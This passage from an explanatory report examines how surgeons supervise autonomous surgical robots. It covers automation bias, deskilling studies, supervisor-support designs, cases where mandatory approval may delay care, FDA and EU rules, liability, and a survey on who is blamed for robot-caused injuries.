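Ficuciello and colleagues want surgeons to be trained to resist automation bias. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so general lessons about AI may not be enough. Surgeons might learn more by practising with a robot programmed to make mistakes. But Sánchez stresses that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

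### Losing skill, or never gaining it

A surgeon who takes over from a robot needs the skill to finish the task, but she may lose that skill if the robot normally does it. The best-known evidence for such a loss in medicine is a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Sánchez reports that doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began to use AI routinely, and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations afterwards. Because the study compared two periods, other changes between them could explain some or all of the difference.

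*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

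| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the remaining gain almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The adjusted odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The lower end would correspond to a fall from 31.9% to about 27%, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase.

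The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so the Norwegian results do not directly contradict the Polish ones. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI came from finding small adenomas. If doctors mainly become worse at finding those, the Norwegian study could have missed the decline.

AI may help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI performed better independent colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. But they reviewed past records of only six doctors, so differences in ability could easily explain the result.

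Nelson, Kas and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants*, studied a skill closer to robotic surgery, which is steering an angled camera like the one in keyhole surgery. Their 24 participants were aged 18 to 25 and had no training. They used a mouse and keyboard to bring a target into view in a simulated room, and practised in four weekly sessions under one of three conditions:

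- no help
- an outside view of the room that showed where the camera was
- a guide that showed which way to move the mouse and which key to press

The researchers added a random error to the target's direction in both aids, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. In a fifth session, everyone worked without help. People who had trained with the outside view moved the camera 1.57 times as far as necessary on average, compared with 2.75 times for those who had followed the guide.

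Nelson and colleagues conclude that the group with the guide did not show significant reliance on it, but with only eight people in each group, the evidence is weak. The difference between the two aids suggests that trainees may learn more from an aid that shows them the situation than from one that gives them instructions, though a larger study would have to confirm this.

These studies apply only partly to surgery. In colonoscopy, the doctor still steers the instrument while the AI looks for polyps, so she gets as much manual practice as before. A robot that did all the sewing would take that practice away, and surgeons could lose more skill as a result. They could still sew by hand in some operations to stay in practice, but nobody yet knows how often they would need to.

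### Designs that could help the supervisor

A robot could signal when a person should take over. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that otherwise the supervisor has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next to decide when to intervene. The team had the robot estimate its own uncertainty as it manipulated soft tissue, and hand control to a person when its uncertainty was high. They tested this on a research version of the da Vinci with real people stepping in, whereas earlier work had mostly simulated both the task and the supervisor.

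With this approach, the robot requests help only when its software rates an error as likely. The software can rate an error as unlikely when the robot is about to make one, so the surgeon still has to watch for errors herself. She may be worse at catching them if she has learned to wait for a request.

A robot that asks for help does not seem to lose much of its supervisors' trust. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), participants supervised a robot that collected objects while they did a separate tracking task. Their average trust rating was 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 7.03 after it asked for help and 6.6 after it failed. Trust was lowest, at 6.17, after they interrupted the robot unprompted, perhaps because people interrupt robots they already distrust.

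Participants also did worse on the tracking task when they interrupted the robot. They scored 82% to 89% on average, depending on the task's speed, but always below 75% when they intervened. A surgeon who operates while supervising a second robotic arm could face the same conflict between tasks, and her work on the patient could suffer.

The robot can also show the surgeon an estimate of its confidence. Wang and colleagues propose an AI assistant that would use uncertainty in its sensor data to give the surgeon feedback and to set tighter limits on its own movement. It would show its detailed reasoning only when its confidence was low or when the surgeon asked, so that she would not have to read explanations all the time. The design is sensible, but they have not measured whether it helps anyone notice an error.

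A simpler response to uncertainty is for the robot to slow down. Colan and colleagues list a robot that adjusts its speed to how confidently it recognises what the surgeon is doing. In the example at the start of this section, halving the speed to 2.5 mm a second would halve the overshoot to 3.75 mm, even if the surgeon reacted no faster.

*Exploring Performance and Trust in Teleoperation* tested guidance through sight and touch outside surgery. The guidance helped people detect failures in a partly autonomous system and gave them a stronger sense of control. They were no faster or more accurate at moving and placing objects, and they reported more effort. Surgeons might find the extra signals more useful or more annoying than the participants did, who were not experts.

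Previewing a movement gives the supervisor time to reject it. The supervisor in the kidney experiment used previews this way, but Kilmer and colleagues did not test the same system without previews, so the benefit is unknown.

Automatic pauses, like the gates on the electric current in the rabbit study, do not depend on the surgeon's reaction time, but they produce false alarms. Each time an instrument stops unnecessarily, the surgeon has to find out why, and after enough of these stops she may begin to override them without checking.

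Software can also monitor the surgeon. The suction robot used EEG and eye tracking to estimate the surgeon's mental workload, and started suction when the workload was high. The estimate was right 80% of the time. That may be accurate enough for deciding when to clear blood, but probably not for deciding whether a supervisor is paying attention.

### Testing the where and how axes

If Ficuciello and colleagues are right, the scheme implies that surgeons will find it harder to supervise a robot in soft tissue than in bone, and harder to supervise a learned policy than a fixed plan. Researchers could test this, but none of the experiments described here varied the site or the method and measured how well a surgeon supervised the robot.

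The closest study is *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), by a different team from the one that proposed the AI assistant. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained four kinds of learned policy to grasp the loose end of a surgical thread above a silicone pad, a task a human assistant normally does after every stitch. The policies succeeded in 50% to 75% of trials. Each policy had 20 trials, so some of that spread may be chance.

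The study's analysis of the failures is more useful for supervision. With few demonstrations, one policy made no coherent attempt in 25% to 30% of trials. With all 160 demonstrations, these breakdowns disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were depth errors, where the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. A supervisor would easily notice an arm that wanders off, but a gripper that stops slightly short looks right until it closes without catching the thread. More training improved the robot but probably made its remaining errors harder to see, though this last point is an inference because the study measured only the robot.

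The best policy also completed 92% of stitches when it worked alongside a surgeon, who handed it the thread. This figure measures their joint performance, and the surgeon may have adapted to the robot in ways nobody recorded.

A direct test would have surgeons supervise four simulated robots, each operating on either bone or soft tissue and following either a fixed plan or a learned policy. The researchers would insert errors and record how many the surgeons caught and how far the instrument had travelled before they caught each one. If the surgeons did equally well in all four conditions, where the robot operates and how it is automated would matter much less for supervision than Ficuciello and colleagues suppose.

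Such an experiment would need about 60 independent errors in each condition, or 240 in all, to have the conventional 80% chance of distinguishing a supervisor who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 70%. Twenty-four surgeons could each face ten errors, but a surgeon who has seen a robot fail several times in one morning will be far more alert than one who has watched it succeed for a year. Making the errors rarer would be more realistic but much more expensive, because at one error in every 20 runs, the same experiment would take 4,800 runs.

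## Cases where human control may cost the patient

Surgeons supervise robots to protect patients, but a rule requiring supervision can harm patients if it denies them a useful operation or delays an urgent one. Ficuciello and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2019 and again in their 2024 chapter.

### Too few experts to supervise

Few surgeons can join vessels less than a millimetre wide, and demand is growing as populations age and diabetes becomes more common. Ficuciello and colleagues consider this task promising for automation because the instruments are fairly standard and engineers understand how the tissue behaves. A robot could let less experienced surgeons offer the operation. The conflict with human control runs as follows:

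1. Automated microsurgery will reach many more patients only if surgeons who are not expert microsurgeons can use it.
2. Whoever uses it must have meaningful control over it.
3. Only expert microsurgeons can have that control.
4. So automated microsurgery will not reach many more patients.

Ficuciello and colleagues present step 3 as a possibility and ask whether training could make it false. It plausibly could, since judging a stitch may be easier than making one. But trainers would need an agreed standard of good work. Meng, Torres-Rodríguez and colleagues write in *An AI Framework for Microanastomosis Motion Assessment* (2026) that assessment has traditionally relied on the subjective judgment of experts, who do not always agree. They propose software that grades how people handle the instruments. Similar software might help a less experienced surgeon judge a robot, but it could miss the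 robot's errors if the software and the robot had learned from the same recordings.

Supervision may also require a lot of operating experience. Yang and colleagues report that success rates for one catheter repair of the heart's mitral valve improve markedly after about 50 cases and are still rising at 200. If supervising a robot takes similar experience, training will not add many supervisors. A surgeon trained only to supervise also cannot finish the operation by hand if the robot stops halfway.

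Another option is for an expert to supervise from a distance. Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H launches program to fund autonomous stroke-treating robots* describes an operator in Florida removing a clot from a human cadaver in Scotland. That was teleoperation, which occupies one expert for each patient, but an expert supervising autonomous robots could cover several. If four robots each needed the expert's attention 10% of the time, at independent moments, two or more would need it at once about 5% of the time. All but one would then have to wait, which is usually possible between stitches when sewing a vessel but not when treating a severe bleed.

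The third way out rejects step 2 and relies on proof that the robot works. Suppose a robot succeeds 98% of the time and an expert catches 90% of its failures before they do harm. The rate of harm is then 0.2%, so an unsupervised robot would need a success rate of 99.8% to match it. It would take about 1,840 successes in a row to put the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 99.8%.

Checking the finished join would reduce the need for such proof. A surgeon who could not have sewn the vessel can still test whether the join is open with a Doppler probe, which uses ultrasound to detect moving blood. However, the probe may not reveal damage that will block the vessel a day later.

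The quality of supervision a robot needs also depends on what would happen to the patient without it. When surgeons remove rectal tumours through the anus, they often leave the wound open because closing it in the narrow space is the hardest part of the operation. Ficuciello and colleagues report that a small but significant number of patients then develop abscesses. Having a robot close the wound under imperfect supervision might be better than leaving it open, but worse than having an expert at a nearby hospital close it.

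Remote supervision is the most credible of the three for now, because it needs neither a new kind of training nor thousands of test operations. It still depends on a reliable connection and local staff who can step in.

### When waiting costs more than acting

An aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery wall, and it can burst. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that a robot working inside the blood vessels might stabilise a patient with such a bleed faster than a surgeon could. They call the question speculative, but the argument is simple:

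1. In some emergencies, delay harms the patient.
2. A surgeon needs time to judge a robot's plan properly.
3. Sometimes the delay does more harm than the mistakes she would catch.
4. In those cases, requiring her approval harms patients on balance.

Only step 3 is really in dispute. Let *e* be the probability that the robot's plan is wrong, *d* the share of wrong plans the surgeon catches, and *H* the amount by which a wrong plan raises the patient's risk of death. If each minute of delay raises that risk by *c*, waiting *t* minutes for approval is worthwhile only if

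*edH* > *ct*

With *e* = 0.05, *d* = 0.8 and *H* = 0.5, approval reduces the risk of death by two percentage points. If each minute of delay adds one point, approval is worth a wait of up to two minutes. If the robot's error rate fell to 1%, that limit would fall to 24 seconds. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores good plans that the surgeon wrongly rejects. But showing that approval increases the risk of death requires estimates of *e* and *d*, and researchers have hardly begun to measure *d* for surgical robots.

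Ficuciello and colleagues consider two alternatives to approval, each of which gives the surgeon less power:

| Option | The surgeon's power | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | She can permit or reject the plan | The robot waits |
| Default action with a veto | She can cancel the plan within a short window | The robot acts when the window closes |
| Restricted unconditional autonomy | She cannot block the plan | The robot acts at once |

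If the robot proceeds unless the surgeon vetoes its plan, a distracted surgeon or a broken connection no longer delays treatment, but nobody stops the robot if the plan is wrong. If the surgeon has five seconds to object and needs ten to understand the scan, she cannot check the plan properly, though she might still catch an obvious error, such as a plan for the wrong side of the body. The robot could give her more time without delaying treatment by steering towards the bleed while she reviews the plan.

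Ficuciello and colleagues propose a new level between levels 3 and 4, called restricted unconditional autonomy, in which the robot plans and carries out a narrow task without anyone's approval. A level 4 robot could perform a whole operation, but under supervision. The new level's place below level 4 is debatable, because it gives the robot a smaller task but more independence. They wrote in 2019 that no surgical robot had reached the new level. They suggest that comparisons with human performance could justify this autonomy, although no such comparison is possible for a task that people cannot do.

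### The implantable defibrillator

Doctors already trust implantable defibrillators, which are not surgical robots, to act without human approval. The device monitors the heart and shocks it if it detects a dangerously fast rhythm. *Beyond Terminator Narratives* (Modi, 2026) still calls this "supervised autonomy" because doctors program the device's limits, can override it and can review what it did. Most of this supervision happens before or after the shock.

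Boersma, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, followed patients with a recent model of defibrillator. At its standard setting, the device checks for 30 out of 40 heartbeats at a rate of about 188 a minute or more. Thirty beats at that rate take less than ten seconds, so there is no time to consult a doctor.

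The defibrillator correctly gave shocks in 61 dangerous episodes, and the shocks ended all of them. But 48 of the 706 patients with device data received at least one unnecessary shock. The estimated chance of receiving an unnecessary shock within a year was 7.1%, compared with 5.9% for a necessary one. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* gives similar first-year rates of unnecessary shocks, 8.7% and about 10%, from two trials of other defibrillators.

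Doctors accept this error rate because a missed episode can kill the patient, while most people survive an unnecessary shock. According to *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, an unnecessary shock can still be traumatic, and patients who receive one have a higher risk of death, though their underlying heart disease may partly explain this. The error rate does not have to be very low, but doctors and patients need to know it to weigh the risks.

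Patients also consent before the device is implanted, but that consent may not last, because someone who is dying may prefer comfort to another painful shock. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* therefore treats continued use of the device as a separate ethical question from implanting it.

A robot that treats a bleeding vessel would share the defibrillator's urgency but few of its other features:

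| | Defibrillator | Robot for a bleeding vessel |
|---|---|---|
| What | Corrects a dangerous heart rhythm | Finds the bleed, chooses a treatment, reaches the vessel and blocks it |
| Where | A fixed position near the heart | Damaged vessels that differ from patient to patient |
| How | Detection rules that a doctor has programmed | Probably learned software to interpret images, combined with planning |
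| Signal | The heart's electrical rhythm | Several indirect signs of bleeding |
| Error rate | Measured in patients | Unknown in patients |
| Consent | Before implantation | Possible with a known aneurysm, but often impossible after an injury |

*Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* points out that AI-enabled devices, unlike those with fixed logic, can change their decision thresholds over time. Even a measured error rate could therefore go out of date.

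The case most like the defibrillator's would be that of a patient with a known aneurysm, a recent scan and an agreement about what the robot may do. But she would have to be near the robot when the aneurysm burst.

### Stopping a bleed without a surgeon

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to build something close to restricted unconditional autonomy. Its *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025) offers about $32.4 million for robots that find and stop bleeding in the abdomen and pelvis, with a medic present but no surgeon. The medic can position the robot and change its instruments, but the system must locate the bleed and decide whether and how to treat it. DARPA calls this "Level 5", although the task is far narrower than a surgeon's full range of work.

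In the first phase, more than 90% of the system's reports of a bleed must be correct, as must more than 90% of its reports of no bleed. Both targets rise to 95% in the second phase. The target for positive reports is easier than it sounds. DARPA says that over 10% of past evacuations for suspected torso bleeding involved no such bleed, so a system that reported a bleed in every one of those people would have been right almost 90% of the time. The target for negative reports matters because such a system could not identify the people who were not bleeding. Even at 95%, one in 20 reports of a bleed could be false, and the robot might then block a healthy vessel.

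The programme supports the speed argument less strongly than it first appears to. It excludes injuries that kill within 30 minutes and gives the robot an hour to stop the bleeding. A distant surgeon could approve a plan in that time if the medic could contact her. DARPA leaves the surgeon out because she may be unavailable, and it does not argue that her approval would take too long.

DARPA also allows a robot to slow the bleeding quickly with a crude method and then treat the exact source. This suggests a sensible compromise for hospitals, in which the robot applies a temporary block by itself and waits for a surgeon's approval before doing anything permanent. Blocking the torso's main artery by hand leaves less than 90 minutes before vital organs may suffer permanent damage, but that is long enough for a surgeon to review the next step. The temporary block would still need a measured error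 rate, but it is narrow and reversible, so it is a better candidate for restricted unconditional autonomy than the whole treatment.

### Access to surgery and levels 4 and 5

Yip and Das argue that fully autonomous robots could bring consistent, high-quality surgery to remote areas. Ficuciello and colleagues reply that such robots may be too expensive for this and might serve only wealthy patients and people with no alternative, such as astronauts and wounded soldiers. That would defeat the argument that the robots make access to surgery fairer, and it would limit the benefit to patients.

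Efforts to widen access have since attracted public funding. In 2026, ARPA-H, a US health research agency, committed up to $175.3 million over five years to a programme for autonomous stroke treatment and tiny medical robots. The agency says that only about 12% of Americans who need a clot removed from a large brain vessel have the procedure, and that half the population lives more than an hour from an advanced care centre. After five years, the teams are supposed to demonstrate fully autonomous operations in realistic models, animals or human cadavers.

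ARPA-H also says that every ten minutes of delay in stroke care adds 39 days of disability. At that rate, an hour's journey adds about 234 days, while waiting 30 seconds for a remote doctor to approve a plan adds about two. The estimate strongly supports putting robots in local hospitals, but gives little reason to remove the doctor's approval.

Yang and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement, with a specialist supervising the robot remotely if necessary. They also argue for some autonomy on economic grounds, saying that teleoperation alone has not brought enough benefit to justify the cost of robots that work inside blood vessels.

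Cost remains a reasonable objection. ARPA-H is paying for development, but hospitals would have to buy and maintain the robots. At a hypothetical $500,000 a year, a robot would cost $1,000 per patient at a city hospital that used it on 500 patients, and $25,000 per patient at a rural hospital that used it on 20. Remote places could therefore have both the greatest need and the highest cost per patient. Actual prices are hard to predict because, as Kilmer and colleagues note, autonomous surgery remains largely confined to academic research.

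Full autonomy has a clearer advantage where remote supervision is impossible. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so a surgeon on Earth could not stop a robot there in time. A medic on a battlefield may have no connection. Ficuciello and colleagues allowed much the same exceptions in 2019. These cases involve few patients. A shortage of specialists could affect far more people, but one specialist supervising several robots would relieve it without level 5 autonomy.

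## What regulators, standards and courts require

The rules for selling surgical robots already depend partly on what a robot does, where in the body it works and how it is automated. Regulators use these distinctions mainly to decide how much evidence a manufacturer must provide, and seldom to decide what the surgeon must do during the operation, which was the purpose Ficuciello and colleagues had in mind.

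### The FDA's routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Lee and colleagues report that the agency treats all surgical robots as Class II, or moderate risk. This follows a precedent from 1993, when the agency cleared AESOP, a robotic arm that held the camera in keyhole surgery. The review times below are approximate figures from MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* and exclude manufacturers' testing time.

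| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show | FDA review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device, called the predicate, is already lawfully on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate | 90 days |
| De Novo | There is no predicate, but the risk is low or moderate | The device is safe and effective, with its risks under control | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III, the highest-risk class | The device is safe and effective, usually with evidence from a clinical trial | 180 to 360 days |

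Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues counted, 44 went through the 510(k) route. The other five, including the AquaBeam, went through De Novo, and each can now serve as a predicate for later robots.

The legal test for equivalence roughly matches the three axes. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Intended use normally covers both the task and the part of the body, so clearance to sell a robot for milling hip bones does not extend to the spine. For the how axis, the device must have the same technology as its predicate, or differences that raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness. A manufacturer that replaced a stored plan with a learned policy would keep the intended use but change the technology, and the FDA would have to judge whether the old robot was still a fair comparison. Lee and colleagues ask whether robots without machine learning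 are safe predicates for robots that have it.

They also warn of "predicate creep". Each new robot may differ only slightly from its predicate, but after several clearances the latest can be far more complex than the first.

The intended use limits what a manufacturer may market the robot for, but US law lets doctors use a lawfully marketed device for other purposes. A surgeon could therefore use the robot on a part of the body that the FDA never considered.

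The FDA has relied on the general assumption that the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments during the operation, which is why it has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015. Lee and colleagues point out that robots at levels 2 and 3 act by themselves, and that their main safeguard is a surgeon who reviews and decides what they should do. Their paper does not describe any FDA rule that varies this safeguard with the tissue or the method.

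### Planned changes to learned software

A learned policy can change every time its developers retrain it. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

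For example, the plan for a gallbladder robot might allow retraining on more recordings if the new version identifies the bile duct at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test images. It could not extend the robot to bowel surgery, because that would change the intended use. The plan therefore allows limited changes to how the robot automates a task, but not to which task it automates or where in the body.

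Under such a plan, a new version could pass every test of the robot and still be harder to supervise. In the experiment on grasping surgical thread, more training removed the obvious failures and left errors that were probably harder to see. The plan should therefore also test whether surgeons catch the robot's mistakes.

Surgeons may not know which parts of a robot use machine learning. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose manufacturers advertised AI or machine learning that did not appear in the FDA's summary documents, and could not explain the discrepancy. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* describes FDA advice on managing the risks of AI devices throughout their use. Managing those risks would be difficult if the public record did not identify the parts that use machine learning.

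### When a robot seems to practise medicine

In a 2017 editorial, Yang and colleagues pointed out that robots at the highest levels of autonomy would resemble doctors as well as devices. A robot that decides which operation a patient needs is arguably practising medicine. The FDA does not regulate medical practice, which in the United States is largely a matter for state medical boards and the profession.

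The FDA could test whether such a robot removes gallbladders safely. No medical board licenses machines, so it is less clear who would judge whether the robot was right to operate on a particular patient. Lee and colleagues want medical societies, regulators and engineers to work out together how to evaluate these robots.

A machine can make decisions and still fall under the FDA's authority. An implantable defibrillator, for example, decides when to shock a patient, and the FDA regulates it as a device. That authority is less clear for a robot that makes the wide range of judgments a surgeon makes.

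Lee and colleagues discuss the possibility that robots at levels 4 and 5 would need premarket approval. The requirement would produce stronger evidence, but the cost could keep out small companies and leave specialties with small markets further behind.

The FDA is still working out its approach. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page draft from September that covers system delays, control of instrument movement, clinical data, labelling and training, among other subjects. According to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, industry and patient groups have asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements and raised questions about animal testing and simulation. In December the agency held a separate workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots. The FDA announced it in *Evaluating Robotic Medical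 Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) as a way to gather experience that can help the agency evaluate benefits and risks.

An FDA discussion paper on generative AI is the clearest sign of a scheme with more than one axis. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one axis runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the harm that a wrong output could do. The second axis is a useful addition to the 2019 scheme, which has no entry for harm. But the two axes do not separate soft tissue from bone, or a fixed plan from a learned policy, unless the difference affects the estimate of harm. Arnold & Porter's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asked whether AI that takes several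 steps by itself, with fewer chances for human review, needs extra oversight.

### What the technical standards add

Two documents from the International Electrotechnical Commission deal with surgical robots, and they have different legal weight. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, the 2017 report that divides a task into generating, selecting, executing and monitoring, is guidance and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it. The manufacturer still decides when and how the operator can stop the robot, as part of its own risk management.

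IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019 and amended in 2023, sets requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment, covering mechanical and heat hazards, faults and usability tests. It includes teleoperated robots, which closed a gap. Their manufacturers had avoided robot standards by using an older international definition that required a robot to have some degree of autonomy.

This standard supplements IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. Under the general standard, a manufacturer may rely on an emergency stop only if the operator can be expected to be near enough, and to react quickly enough, to prevent harm. A stop button does not meet this requirement if the instrument could reach an artery before anyone reacts. Many other rules on oversight have no such requirement about time. The general standard also requires that pressing the stop not create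 a new hazard.

Both documents are voluntary in themselves, though manufacturers often use standards to show regulators that a device is safe. The 2017 report classifies autonomy by function, meaning what is automated. Neither document sets different duties for surgeons operating on bone and those operating on bowel.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The European Union regulates surgical robots mainly through *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) on medical devices. One of its rules classifies devices by where in the body they are used, and normally puts surgical instruments intended specifically for direct contact with the heart or the central nervous system in Class III, the strictest class. Another rule puts a treatment device in Class III if its own diagnosis largely determines the treatment, as with an automated external defibrillator. A robot that found and sealed a bleed by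 itself could plausibly fall under that rule. A higher class brings stricter checks by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale, but does not specify how closely a surgeon must watch the robot.

The EU's AI Act adds explicit rules on human oversight, but they do not yet apply to surgical robots. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to AI in products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. Until then, surgical robots are regulated mainly under the medical device regulation. A few general duties under the AI Act already apply, including one to support AI literacy among staff.

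From August 2028, a robot with high-risk AI will have to meet both laws. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that industry groups wanted all the requirements to come through medical device law, and that the European Parliament had proposed a similar change. The final text made that change for machinery but not for medical devices.

Three provisions could still alter what applies to a particular robot:

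- A robot on sale before 2 August 2028 comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter for public hospitals if they count as public authorities.
- By August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where duties under the AI Act can be limited because medical device law gives equal protection. The duty of human oversight is among those it may limit.
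- The European Commission (2025) has separately proposed a revision of medical device law. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that it would move medical devices to the same part of the Act as machinery. If legislators adopted it, the oversight rules would reach surgical robots mainly through medical device law.

The AI Act covers a robot only if some part of it is an AI system, meaning one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Coverage therefore depends on how the robot's task is automated. The Act would probably not cover a bone mill that only follows a stored path, but it would cover SRT-H, which chooses movements with neural networks. The amendment also excludes AI that serves only convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger health. Whether it excludes an automatic camera could therefore depend on whether losing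 sight of an instrument near an artery would endanger the patient. The Act does not cover robots built exclusively for the military, as a battlefield surgery robot might be.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. Its details match three of the four parts of meaningful human control fairly well:

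| Part of meaningful human control | What Article 14 requires |
|---|---|
| Information | The supervisor can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output |
| Competence | The supervisor can stay aware of automation bias; another article requires hospitals to assign people with suitable training |
| Authority | The supervisor can override the system, decide not to use it, or stop it in a safe state |
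| Time | Nothing explicit |

A regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if the supervisor has no time to act, but the article doesn't specify how much time is enough. The term "safe state" also needs interpretation in surgery, because stopping a robot partway through a step can leave the patient bleeding.

Article 14 comes closer than the other rules to what Ficuciello and colleagues proposed. It requires oversight in proportion to the "risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but gives no scale for these factors. The level of autonomy describes what is automated, and the context of use can include the surgical site. The list omits the method of automation, so a learned policy requires closer oversight only if someone shows that it adds risk. For remote biometric identification, the article normally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.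 Legislators have not written a similarly precise rule for human control in surgery.

The July amendment added a list of codes for notified bodies that again classifies systems by how they work. It has separate codes for expert systems, machine learning on images and video, generative AI, and emerging techniques, including AI agents. A notified body uses the codes to specify which kinds of system it is applying to assess. The technique a robot uses therefore affects which notified bodies may assess it, but not how a surgeon supervises it.

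The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change control plans. A change that the manufacturer planned in the original assessment does not count as a "substantial modification". A hospital that retrained a robot on its own recordings could make such a modification and so take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

### Who is liable when a supervised robot errs

After an injury, a patient may have a claim against three parties:

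- The surgeon is liable for negligence if she fell below the standard of a competent surgeon and this caused the injury.
- The hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence, or for its own failures in training, maintenance or deciding who may use the robot.
- The manufacturer may be liable if the robot was defective or came with inadequate warnings.

Autonomy makes negligence harder to judge. If few surgeons have supervised a learned policy, there is no settled standard of competent supervision. Duties based on the surgical site and the method of automation could give a court a standard for judging the surgeon's conduct.

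*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022) points to the US "learned intermediary" doctrine, which tends to shift liability towards doctors. Under this doctrine, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor about a device's risks has a defence against a patient who says nobody warned him. But in a 2017 case about a prostate operation with the da Vinci, the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the manufacturer also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot. A hospital needs such warnings to decide which surgeons may use the robot and how much training they need.

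A device's route through the FDA also affects who can be sued. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety, whereas a 1996 ruling had left room for such claims after 510(k) clearance. If the FDA required premarket approval for highly autonomous robots, their manufacturers would face a stricter review before sale but probably lose fewer lawsuits afterwards. Injured patients would then have more reason to sue the surgeon or the hospital.

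By contrast, new EU product liability rules explicitly treat software as a product. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. This could help someone injured by a neural network whose error nobody can fully explain.

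### The iRobotSurgeon survey

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022) reports the iRobotSurgeon survey, in which members of the public read five stories where a patient was harmed and chose who was most responsible: the surgeon, the manufacturer, the hospital or someone else. The survey ran throughout 2020 and collected 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries. Volunteers shared it on social media, and some respondents came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and were paid a dollar each.

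| Story | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely through a robot cuts a major blood vessel | The operating surgeon, 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gives the surgeon the wrong position for a vessel, and the vessel is cut | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A robot misplaces a screw in the spine, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A robot replaces a hip as planned under supervision, but the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
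| A robot uses its own new technique for pancreatic cancer and cannot manage a complication | Manufacturer, 36.7% |

In the last story, 33.4% of respondents blamed the surgeon and 23.3% blamed the hospital. The study treats the blame on the surgeon as support for the worry about moral crumple zones, because she had no part in the decisions about the operation. But she had referred the patient for it, and some respondents may have blamed her for that.

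The survey is weaker evidence about autonomy itself, because the stories also differ in what went wrong. The manufacturer got most of the blame whenever the robot clearly malfunctioned, even in the telescope story, where the surgeon made every decision. In the hip story nothing malfunctioned, and only about 14% blamed the manufacturer. A better test would change only how much the robot did by itself, keeping the injury and its cause the same. A further test could vary the tissue and the method, to see whether people expect more of a surgeon who supervises a learned policy in soft tissue.

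Respondents were not a random sample, and they had to choose one main culprit, whereas courts can often divide liability. Still, the results matter in countries where juries decide negligence cases, because a jury might blame a surgeon who could not have prevented the injury.

### What patients should know before they consent

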